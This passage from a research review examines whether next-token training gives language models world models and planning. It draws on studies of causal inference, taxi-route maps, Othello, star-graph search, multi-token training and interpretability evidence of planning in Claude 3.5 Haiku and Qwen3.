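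More direct evidence comes from a transformer trained on an artificial language about causes. *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) starts with systems of four variables. Each variable is a weighted sum of the earlier ones, plus a constant and a little noise. The four constants and six weights can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible systems. Each system has an arbitrary four-letter name.

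The training text contained two kinds of string. A data string gave a system's name, any interventions (such as forcing the third variable to be −1.5), and the noisy values that resulted. An inference string gave some observations and any interventions, followed by the correct answer to a counterfactual question about what the variables would have been if someone had intervened.

To answer such a question, the network has to infer the noise from the observed values and then recalculate the result with the changed value. Suppose that V2 equals V1 plus noise, and that V1 was 2 and V2 was 2.1. The noise must have been 0.1, so if someone had set V1 to −1, V2 would have been −0.9.

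For 1,000 of the systems, the training text contained only data strings. The network's counterfactual answers about those systems were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.017 for the rest. Always giving the average answer would have produced an error of 2.237. As Butkus and Kriegeskorte argue, the network must have combined the structure it found in the data strings with an inference method it learned from examples about other systems.

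Linear probes could partly read the ten numbers from the network's activations. At the best layer for each number, accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, compared with 33% for guessing. In one example, the researchers edited a weight from 0 to 1, and the network's answers changed to those they had calculated for the altered system.

This experiment is a counterexample to the strong form of a view held by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who has argued that networks trained to predict passively observed data can learn only associations. The network learned from passive data, but text can describe interventions even if the network never makes any. The training text was far more systematic than ordinary writing, however. It marked every intervention with a special token, contained about 3,000 data strings on each system over all of training, and included worked counterfactual answers for 58,049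 systems.

### A street map from taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that checking whether a model's next token is legal is too easy a test. They describe a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

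A model that predicts the next token almost perfectly may still be far from recovering the rules, although perfect prediction would guarantee that it had recovered them. As in Zero-One-Random, two different states can allow the same next token and differ only in what can follow later. The researchers therefore proposed two tests that use longer continuations. If two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should find the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

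The researchers applied the tests to transformers trained on routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of taxi rides, using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and then directions such as "east" and "north". They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after randomly changing the length of each street to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. The top predicted turn was legal almost 100% of the time for all three models. They also introduced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

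| Training routes | Location decoded | Same state treated alike | Distinguishing continuations found | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The researchers also reconstructed a street map from each model's routes. They started from the real intersections and added a false street only when a generated route required one. The map for the random-walk model had streets running in directions that contradicted their labels, and flyovers above other streets. Random errors would not produce such a map, because when the researchers inserted errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the resulting map was much closer to the real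 one.

Some of the poor scores arise because the models were imitating shortest routes. The tests count a turn as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, so it would miss many of the continuations that distinguish one state from another. But it would make the same predictions for any two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, because the shortest way from there doesn't depend on how the taxi arrived. The 10% score on the test of whether models treat such routes alike is therefore a real failure.

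Failure after detours is less surprising, because the shortest-route data contains no wrong turns and the model was therefore never trained to predict what follows one. The random-walk model had trained on wandering routes and handled detours well, even though its implied map was incoherent. A model can evidently reach its destination after many forced changes of direction even when its implied map is impossible.

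Two versions of Othello-GPT showed a similar contrast. The version trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves. The version trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the researchers forced it to make unusual moves, even though a probe could read the board from it fairly well.

Vafa and colleagues also gave chat models available in 2024 puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated them alike only 21% of the time, and the best model 53%. The scores are weak evidence about next-token prediction alone, because the models had been through post-training, and about current systems, because the models are now old.

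Later work suggests why next-token training may fail to merge histories that lead to the same state. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained small transformers to find routes through networks of 100 points. They compared the models' internal activity for histories that had different next tokens but the same token after that. In a street-like network, ordinary training made this activity no more similar than it was for random pairs of histories. Training the model to predict two tokens at once made it noticeably more similar.

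That change had a drawback, which the researchers showed in a tiny model with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Predicting two steps ahead also strengthened a link from A to D, which never occurred in the data, because C and D both lead to E. Predicting further ahead can therefore bring related states together while encouraging illegal shortcuts between them.

### Orbits without gravitation

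How a model learns a new task may also show what it has already learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model, that is, trained it a little further, to output the force of gravity on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

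The researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best matched its force predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. None was close to Newton's, and three didn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the masses, velocities and positions directly.

The data may explain part of this failure. The sun pulls more strongly on a heavier planet, but that planet is also proportionally harder to move, so its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another, so the model had very little information about their masses, on which the force depends. But it did have their distances from the sun, so missing information about mass can't explain why distance was absent from the formulas. A strange formula also doesn't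 mean that the model was applying it, since a search for formulas will return one even when the predictions have little pattern.

The same researchers used a more general version of the test on Othello. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a small sample of games with those labels, and repeated this with new labels. A model that uses the board to learn the labels should give the same label to any two games that reach the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this measure, where 1 is perfect, while one that started from scratch scored 0.71. The already trained transformer was also worse at giving different boards different labels, scoring 0.62 against 0.84.

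Models trained on Othello were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Models fine-tuned to output the whole board often got some squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Next-token training rewards a model for identifying which moves are currently legal, and these models seem to have organised much of what they learned around legal moves.

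### How transformers track a series of shuffles

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the procedures that transformers learn for tracking a state through many changes. The transformers had to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles. Mathematicians can translate many other tracking problems into the five-object version, including following any machine with a fixed number of states.

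Most of the models had already learned to predict ordinary text. The researchers then trained them on the correct order after every shuffle, so the experiment is evidence of what transformers can learn when training supplies the state. It doesn't establish that they would learn the same procedures from text alone.

Some models combined the shuffles in groups. One layer worked out the combined effect of each neighbouring pair, the next layer did the same for each group of four, and so on, so seven layers can cover 128 shuffles. Applying the shuffles one at a time would require a layer for each, and the researchers found no sign that the models did this. The intermediate results of the grouping method describe the effect of a series of actions, whatever the starting order, so they are closer to a rule for change than to a record of the current state.

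Other models first used a shortcut to rule out half of the possible final orders. Any shuffle is equivalent to an odd or even number of swaps between two objects, so counting the odd shuffles shows whether the final order is odd or even. These models then used a version of the grouping method to choose among the remaining orders.

Li, Guo and Andreas supported this account with probes and by transplanting activations from one sequence into another. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce models that used different procedures. Both kinds of model handled sequences up to about the training length and then became sharply less accurate, but those that used grouping alone generally did better on longer sequences. Models that are equally accurate on familiar lengths can therefore differ in accuracy on longer ones.

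Transformers can in principle track more complicated systems in a similar way. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves this for systems built in tiers, where the state of the lower tiers determines how the next one changes. A separate block of layers tracks each tier and passes its results to the next block, so the number of layers grows with the number of tiers. The proof shows that a network can represent this solution but leaves open whether training would find it.

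### What each test measures

The favourable and unfavourable results can both be right because the tests measure different things. Othello networks trained on random games do well on tests of decoding, editing and consistency but poorly on tests of transfer.

A probe extracts one fact from a network's activations, but fine-tuning can use anything they contain, such as the order of the moves. A network could therefore represent the board almost perfectly and still, after fine-tuning on a few examples, give different labels to two games that reached the same board through different sequences of moves. Nanda and colleagues' probes needed around 100,000 training examples to converge, so their success doesn't imply that the network would learn a new task about the board from a small sample.

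Editing the decoded state shows that the network uses it, but each edit starts from a single history, so it doesn't test whether different routes to the same state have the same effect. Consistency tests check this directly, without looking inside the network. In the shortest-route taxi model, a probe could usually read the taxi's location, but the model rarely treated two routes to the same state alike. The model may combine the location with traces of the route, or it may store the location and hardly use it. Editing the decoded location would help to tell which.

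Transfer is the most demanding of the four tests because it depends on how a model learns as well as on what it contains. When a model fails, the state may still be present, but new learning doesn't use it. This is a serious weakness for anyone hoping that a model trained on one kind of prediction will apply its knowledge elsewhere. Zhu points out that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. For a next-token predictor, those are the properties that improve predictions on its training data.

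In both Othello and Manhattan, models trained on random behaviour tracked the state much better than models trained on skilled behaviour. They also had more data, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The taxi model trained on routes with traffic was much larger than the shortest-route model and had about ten times as many sequences, but did no better after detours. Skilled players and drivers avoid most of the available moves, so their records contain little information about where those moves lead. Planning involves comparing such moves before making one, so performance after detours is more relevant to planning than a probe's accuracy on ordinary routes.

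## Why predicting one token can require looking further ahead

Planning, the third step in the argument, could arise from training that scores one token at a time, because the correct probability for the next token often depends on what is likely to come after it. Suppose a text describes a woman who looks after a small firm's books, then says "she works as". The next words are "an accountant" with probability 0.6, "a bookkeeper" with probability 0.3 or "a clerk" with probability 0.1, so the next token is "an" with probability 0.6 and "a" with probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A model that went only by how common the two articles are might give "an" a probability of 0.2 and "a" a probability of 0.8. Its average loss at this token would be 1.52 bits, while the lowest possible average is 0.97 bits.

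The same reasoning applies to every token. The correct probability of a token y is a sum over all the continuations that begin with it:

P(y | text so far) = Σ P(continuation | text so far)

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens, so a network can't compute this sum by listing them all and needs a shortcut. It might predict the likely jobs and derive the article's probability from them, or it might have learned that "an" follows this kind of sentence about 60% of the time. Either method gives the right probability on familiar text.

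A model can also assign the right probability without having chosen a job. If the program that generates the text randomly draws "a", the draw rules out "accountant", and the model adapts by giving "bookkeeper" a probability of 0.75 and "clerk" 0.25. Planning would mean representing a particular job in advance and choosing the article to suit it. Researchers can test for this only by examining and altering the network's activity.

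### Scoring whole texts

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes the exact link between a token and its possible continuations. It compares next-token models with energy-based models, which give each complete response a score R and a probability proportional to exp(R). An energy-based model takes the whole response into account by design, but calculating an exact probability requires a sum over every possible response.

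The score R can be split into rewards r(s, y), one for each token y added to the text so far, s. The equivalent next-token model then gives each possible token the score

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

where

V(s) = log Σ exp q(s, y′)

The logarithm is natural, and the sum runs over every token y′ that could come next. The probability of y is exp[q(s, y) − V(s)]. V is a "log-sum-exp" that condenses everything that could follow into one number. When y is the marker that ends the text, nothing can follow, so q equals r.

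In the accountant example, suppose each article has a reward of 0, and "accountant", "bookkeeper" and "clerk" have rewards of log 6, log 3 and log 1. Only "accountant" can follow "an", so V after "an" is log 6. Either "bookkeeper" or "clerk" can follow "a", so V after "a" is log(3 + 1) = log 4. The scores of "an" and "a" are therefore log 6 and log 4, which give "an" a probability of 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6, as before. Without V, the two articles would have equal scores and a probability of 0.5 each.

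V counts every possible continuation, not just the best one. If three jobs that take the article "a" each had a reward of log 3, "a" would have a probability of 9/15 = 0.6, although "accountant" would still be the most likely single job.

The equation for q is a special case of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. A Bellman equation defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. In the ordinary version, a situation is worth as much as the best action available there. The soft version instead uses the log-sum-exp of the values of all available actions, which is correct for an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Because the action's only effect is to add that token to the text, Blondel and colleagues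 can write down the solution directly by working backwards from the end of the text.

This also limits what the result implies about world models. The equation needs a rule for how actions change the state, but here each action just adds a token to the text. Any knowledge of how the outside world responds to actions would have to enter through the rewards.

### Every predictor has a reward

The correspondence runs in both directions, so it gives a reward for any next-token model at all:

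r(s, y) = q(s, y) − V(s followed by y)

If q is the logarithm of the model's own probabilities, the exponentials add up to 1, so V is always 0. The reward for a token is then the logarithm of the probability that the model already gave it. A program that prints heads or tails at random also has such a reward, which scores all sequences of the same length equally, and the program is optimal for it. Such a reward is therefore no evidence that a model has a goal. That evidence would have to come from how the model behaves when circumstances change.

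A reward is more informative when someone chooses it independently of the model's behaviour, as developers do in post-training. A common method rewards whole responses while penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. Ideally, this multiplies each response's old probability by exp(R), where R is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A reward for a later word can therefore change the choice of an earlier one. If developers gave "clerk" a reward of log 4, the three jobs would have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, and the probability of "a" would rise from 0.4 to 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54.

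Blondel and colleagues also prove that the lowest possible prediction loss is the same for both kinds of model, and that teacher forcing is enough to define a next-token model that reaches it. They checked this with very small vocabularies and short texts, for which they could compute every sum exactly. The two kinds of model reached the same loss, and their loss curves were similar during training.

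The proof assumes that q can be any function, as if the model stored a separate number for every possible text and next token. A real network has to compute q from a limited number of weights. Blondel and colleagues show that if a network's scores are never wrong by more than ε, the divergence between its distribution over responses of up to T tokens and the ideal one is at most 2Tε. For 200 tokens and a maximum error of 0.001, the divergence is at most 0.4. But the bound depends on the worst error in any context, including contexts that almost never appear in training.

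*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* acknowledges that the network computing q must both score the current token and estimate the value of everything that might follow, using only the text so far. This can be very hard, for example when a document gives a long number followed by its prime factors. According to the conference's plain-language summary of the paper, a model that predicts perfectly is "inherently acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". That is a fair description of a perfect predictor, but no trained network predicts perfectly.

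### Two sources of information about later tokens

Real networks contain some information about tokens beyond the next one. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations, which they call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position only because it will help at a later one. With breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the current token also happen to help predict later ones. The accountant example fits the breadcrumbs explanation, since information about the job helps the model predict first "an" and then "accountant". A model would be pre-caching if it read two prices in a story and immediately added them in case a later sentence gave the total.

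They built their artificial task to make pre-caching useful. Each position has a random number x, and the correct output is usually x, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. Ten sines are hard to compute in one step, so a network does better if it computes each one when its number arrives. A two-layer transformer learned to do this even when p was 0.01, so that any given sine had a 90% chance of never being needed. Probes detected the sine for the current position after the first layer, and the sines for earlier positions only after the second.

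On natural text, where pre-caching helped much less, Wu and colleagues also measured how much preparing for later tokens worsens an ordinarily trained model's prediction of the current one. They trained a second network that had access to the ordinary model's activity at earlier positions but only had to predict the current token. Its loss was 3.26, compared with 3.28 for the ordinary model, so the effect was very small.

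The training passages were 64 tokens long, so the experiments could not detect preparation over longer distances. The amount of pre-caching also does not measure the amount of planning. A network can pre-cache without planning, for example by storing a sine for later without choosing any future output. A network that picks "an" because it has already selected "accountant" would be planning without pre-caching, since the information is useful immediately.

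### The star-graph task

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) contains the best-known evidence that ordinary training can fail to produce lookahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to predict well. They distinguish this from the common objection that even a model that has learned to predict well accumulates errors when it is used. For example, a model with a 1% chance of error at each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens.

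Their task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the model must write the path between them. A small example has these connections:

2→8, 7→3, 9→4, 5→2, 3→9, 7→5

The start is 7 and the goal is 8. Working backwards is easy, because only 2 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 2, and only 7 leads to 5. The answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. Working forwards, the model has to choose between 3 and 5 before it has any sign of which branch reaches the goal.

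Teacher forcing turns this answer into three predictions after the starting point:

1. Given the path 7, predict 5. The model can do this reliably only by tracing the branch back from 8.
2. Given the path 7, 5, predict 2. Only one connection starts at 5, so the model can look it up.
3. Given the path 7, 5, 2, predict 8. Again, one lookup is enough.

The model soon learns the lookup, which is correct everywhere except at the first branch. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned it, the later tokens no longer provide a training signal for tracing a path backwards. With d branches, a model that guesses the first step has a loss of log₂ d bits there and zero afterwards. When it generates the path itself, it picks a branch at random and follows it to the end,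 so it is right only 1/d of the time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found this pattern in transformers and in Mamba, a recurrent network. They trained the models on 200,000 graphs, with up to 500 passes through the data for those that needed less compute. The models fitted their training graphs perfectly, but their accuracy on new graphs of the same shape was about 1/d. When they were forced to take a random first step, nearly all the models followed that branch almost without error.

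The first token alone could in principle teach the network the whole method, but getting only part of the method right does not improve the prediction. If a network must combine five operations and has ten candidates for each, there are 100,000 possible combinations. If a single wrong operation ruins the answer, 99,999 of them do no better than guessing. Gradual training therefore has no partial success to build on, and the network memorises the first steps of its training graphs instead.

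This is consistent with the theorem about the lowest possible loss. A perfect next-token predictor would give the correct first step a probability of 1, and the objective does penalise a model that guesses. Blondel and colleagues conclude that the problem is the difficulty of reaching the minimum, not the objective. But a solution that training can't find does little to support a claim about what prediction produces in practice.

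Bachmann and Nagarajan tested two remedies. One replaced the path in the model's input with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, where the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first, but in most cases it could not fit even its training examples. The other reversed the path, so that it ran from the goal to the start. Every step then became a lookup, and even small models trained from scratch could learn the task. However, this requires knowing in advance which order makes the problem easy.

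They suspect that fiction presents a similar problem, though they did not test this. An author may decide on a backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve, but a model can learn to predict the resolution from the preceding pages without learning how to set one up.

### Practice on the intermediate steps

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) confirmed the failure on graphs with only nine nodes, even when the model trained on a constant supply of new graphs. But several small changes made the task learnable with ordinary teacher forcing. They included hiding some of the path during training, mixing branches of different lengths, and naming a point partway along a branch as the target.

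According to Frydenlund, these changes work because they let the model practise parts of the method. In the small example, a target of 5 is next to the start, a target of 2 requires one step back, and a target of 8 requires two. Some of the changes leave the Clever Hans cheat available, so the cheat can't fully explain the failure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise reports that the first token is particularly hard to learn in isolation.

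The hard part seems to be linking several connections within one prediction, rather than choosing a branch. In another test, Frydenlund asked models to list the first node of each branch with the node at its end. The models could identify which branch came next in the list, so they only had to follow it, but they learned the task in just 4 of 80 runs.

These results weaken the case against next-token prediction as a general method, because natural text contains dependencies of many lengths, which gives models the kind of practice that the original task lacks. But they don't show that this practice is enough, since every change Frydenlund tried stopped working as the graphs grew. When Frydenlund went back to a fixed set of training graphs and other features of the original set-up, naming partway targets succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs.

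### Changing the data or the objective

In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept next-token prediction but changed the training data. In about half the examples, they copied a later part of the path and inserted it between special markers before the first branch. They trained versions of Llama 3.2, an existing family of language models, on 200,000 graphs. The table gives the share of new graphs that each model solved.

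| Model and training | 2 branches, length 5 | 5 branches, length 5 | 20 branches, length 5 | 2 branches, length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, ordinary data | 50% | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 billion, inserted future tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 billion, inserted future tokens, writes part of the path first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| 3 billion, ordinary data | 100% | 100% | 5% | 50% |
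| 3 billion, inserted future tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With ordinary next-token training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved the two smaller graphs but remained at chance on the other two. The model with inserted tokens improved even when it wrote the path directly, which suggests that practice at predicting later nodes also taught it to find the first one.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. They trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once, but used only the usual next-token output to write answers. On graphs with two five-node paths, accuracy stayed at 50% with ordinary next-token training, however much data they used. Training the models to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

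Multi-token training might have helped only by preventing the cheat, so a further test used a tree that branches at every step, where looking up the next connection is never enough to find the answer. Ordinary training now improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. On a logic task that requires finding true-or-false values to satisfy a list of conditions, models with ordinary training solved 10% of the problems, while those trained to predict seven tokens at a time solved 87%. On an arithmetic puzzle, the improvement was only from 60% to 65%.

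Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer to find out why. The network can solve a small star graph if its first layer attends to the goal and its second layer finds the node before the goal. In ordinary training from a neutral starting point, the first layer learns only through a second layer that has not yet learned anything. They prove that this pushes the first layer's attention away from the goal. Predicting an extra token, which in this task is the goal itself, trains the first layer directly. The proof covers only one tiny graph and one starting point, but in that case the training signal led the network away from a solution it could represent.

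Adding prediction targets does not always solve the problem. On graphs with five branches of length five, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token training with four outputs failed, while training a model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear gave perfect accuracy. The amount of data also matters, since Teoh and colleagues point out that some successful methods used a new set of graphs for every training step and did worse with the original 200,000 graphs.

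Models that don't have to write from left to right can avoid the difficult first choice. Diffusion language models start with hidden tokens and fill them in, in any order, over several rounds. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), standard versions solved nearly all the star graphs. A successful run filled in the path from the goal back to the start, while a failed one guessed from left to right. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) explains that the backward route has no junctions, so following it takes only single-step lookups.

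In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) kept the left-to-right order but gave the model more computation before it output a token. At selected points, the network fed its internal activity back into itself for several steps, and training compared the results with the next several tokens. On mazes and Sudoku, this method did substantially better than ordinary training.

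### How many steps ahead

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far ahead a model can learn to look without practising on shorter problems. Each model trained on branches of a single length and had to predict only the first node on the correct branch, so it had no revealed path to follow. The researchers counted a length as learned if the model did clearly better than chance with at least one number of branches.

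A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to look three steps ahead but not four, and making it larger didn't help. The much larger language models GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training on the task. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only by putting examples in the prompt, reached seven with its written reasoning switched off. These large models had also been through post-training, so their scores don't isolate what next-token prediction produces.

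Models could use the method on longer problems than they could learn it from. Those trained only on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, but those trained on shorter problems could solve some of up to eight steps. When they failed, they often named a node on the correct branch that was too close to the goal, as if they had started tracing backwards and stopped early. Xu and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems managed at least 15 steps. The five-step limit on direct training therefore reflects the lack of practice on easier problems as well as the network's design.

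Models can solve problems with many more steps when they write down their working. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, models trained on examples that traced the branch backwards in text learned to solve twenty-step problems in only 20 training updates. Each written node becomes part of the context, so one prediction that requires twenty steps becomes twenty predictions that require one step each. Next-token training can easily teach this procedure if the text shows the working before the answer, but much published writing leaves the working out or gives the conclusion first.

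## Evidence of planning inside language models

When a model writes down its working, anyone can read the plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the term latent planning for planning that the model doesn't write down, and set two conditions for it. Both concern an internal representation of a word or idea that the model has not yet written:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word later, after at least one other token.
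- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

In the accountant example, a representation of "accountant" would have to make the model write both "accountant" and the "an" before it. Given "The capital of Texas", a model might already represent "Austin", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

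### Why decoding a future word isn't enough

Several earlier studies trained probes to read upcoming words or topics from a model's activity, and some treated success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe can succeed even when the task requires no planning. If a program counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could easily read the number three places ahead. As with the Othello board, decoding the information doesn't show that the model uses it, either to produce the later word or to choose the words in between.

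The researchers tested this by giving models the opening sentence of a children's story and asking for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe could predict fairly well, from the activity at the end of the prompt, which of four common animals the model would mention. The researchers then replaced that activity, in every layer, with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept the original one.

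The information may have been spread over several positions, so replacing one would not be enough. But the words before the animal didn't indicate which animal was coming either. For example, one model wrote about a "small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

### Lookahead in a chess network

Earlier causal evidence comes from chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the program Leela Chess Zero. They switched off the program's usual search through possible continuations, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass.

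On hard chess puzzles that the network solved, a probe predicted with 92% accuracy the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, compared with 15% for probes on a copy of the network with random weights. Altering the network's activity on that square made the network less likely to choose the right first move, by enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

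This is weak evidence about language models because the network was trained to match the results of tree searches by an earlier version of the program. Its training targets therefore already reflected a lot of lookahead. The study shows that a network can learn to do some of this lookahead in a single pass, but not that it would learn to do so by predicting human writing.

Lookahead also doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles for which the network had the right move at an intermediate layer but output a different one. On these puzzles, the network still showed the signs of lookahead that Jenner and colleagues had found. The later layers favoured safer moves, and when the researchers counteracted that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

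### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, completes rhyming couplets. The researchers expected the model to improvise until the end of the line and then pick a word that rhymed. They had set out to show that it did not plan, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

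The researchers trained a substitute for part of the network to make the model's activity easier to interpret. It consists of 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a rhyming sound. The researchers traced which features contributed to a given word, then altered those features in the original model to check the result.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses a rhyming couplet as its main example of planning. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a different line ending in "habit". Adding a feature for "green" made it write a sensible line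 that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same changes had no effect at any other token.

These results meet the forward condition. For the backward condition, the researchers traced the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to "like a starving rabbit". Without the "rabbit" features, the model used a construction that suited "habit" instead.

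The researchers also added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with the "green" feature added and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" with the "rabbit" feature added. Both lines lead naturally to their last word.

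Adding a plan shows what the model can do with it, but doesn't measure how often the model forms plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They chose their published examples from cases where their method worked, and the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

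### Choosing "a" or "an" in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen used similar tools on Qwen3, a family of language models with public weights, in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and checked whether the next word was "a" or "an". For each article, they measured recall, which is how often the model chose that article when it was required.

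Every model had a recall above 80% for "a", the more common article. The two smallest models had zero recall for "an" because they always chose "a". Recall for "an" rose steadily through the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, but only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80%.

A model could choose the right article without planning, so the researchers looked for features that represented the upcoming noun, such as "accountant". They set these features to zero when the model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five when it had chosen the wrong one.

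Removing the features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and amplifying them made it much more likely, including in the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the models' default and they need information about the noun only to produce "an". Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help.

Hanna and Ameisen considered two simpler explanations. The first is that the "accountant" feature might be linked directly to the output "an" because the two words often appear together. To test this, they amplified the noun features again while holding all the model's other features fixed. This now made the output worse as often as it made it better, so most of the noun features' influence must pass through other features, including some that promote "an". The second explanation is that the model treats "an accountant"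 as a single long word, which would require no planning.

A second task makes that less likely, because a phrase such as "is 1 dog left" is much harder to explain as one long word. The models read, for example, that there had been five dogs and four had left, and then had to continue "Now there". The right verb is "is" when one dog remains and "are" otherwise. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters could do the subtraction but mostly failed to produce "is", writing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The larger models always chose the right verb, and changing their features for the number changed which verb they chose.

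The ability didn't extend to every similar task. When the models had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", recall for "la" never exceeded 60%, and the researchers found few features for the coming noun. In Chinese, a number normally needs a measure word before the noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". On ten Chinese sentences, replacing the features for one noun with those for another produced the expected measure word between 20% and 52% of the time, with larger models generally doing better. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, where it most reduces the loss.

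Planning may appear late because it is hard to learn, so a model first uses up simpler ways of improving its predictions. Teacher forcing may further weaken the pressure to plan, since the training text supplies "an" even when the model wrongly prefers "a".

### Weak planning in Qwen3's couplets

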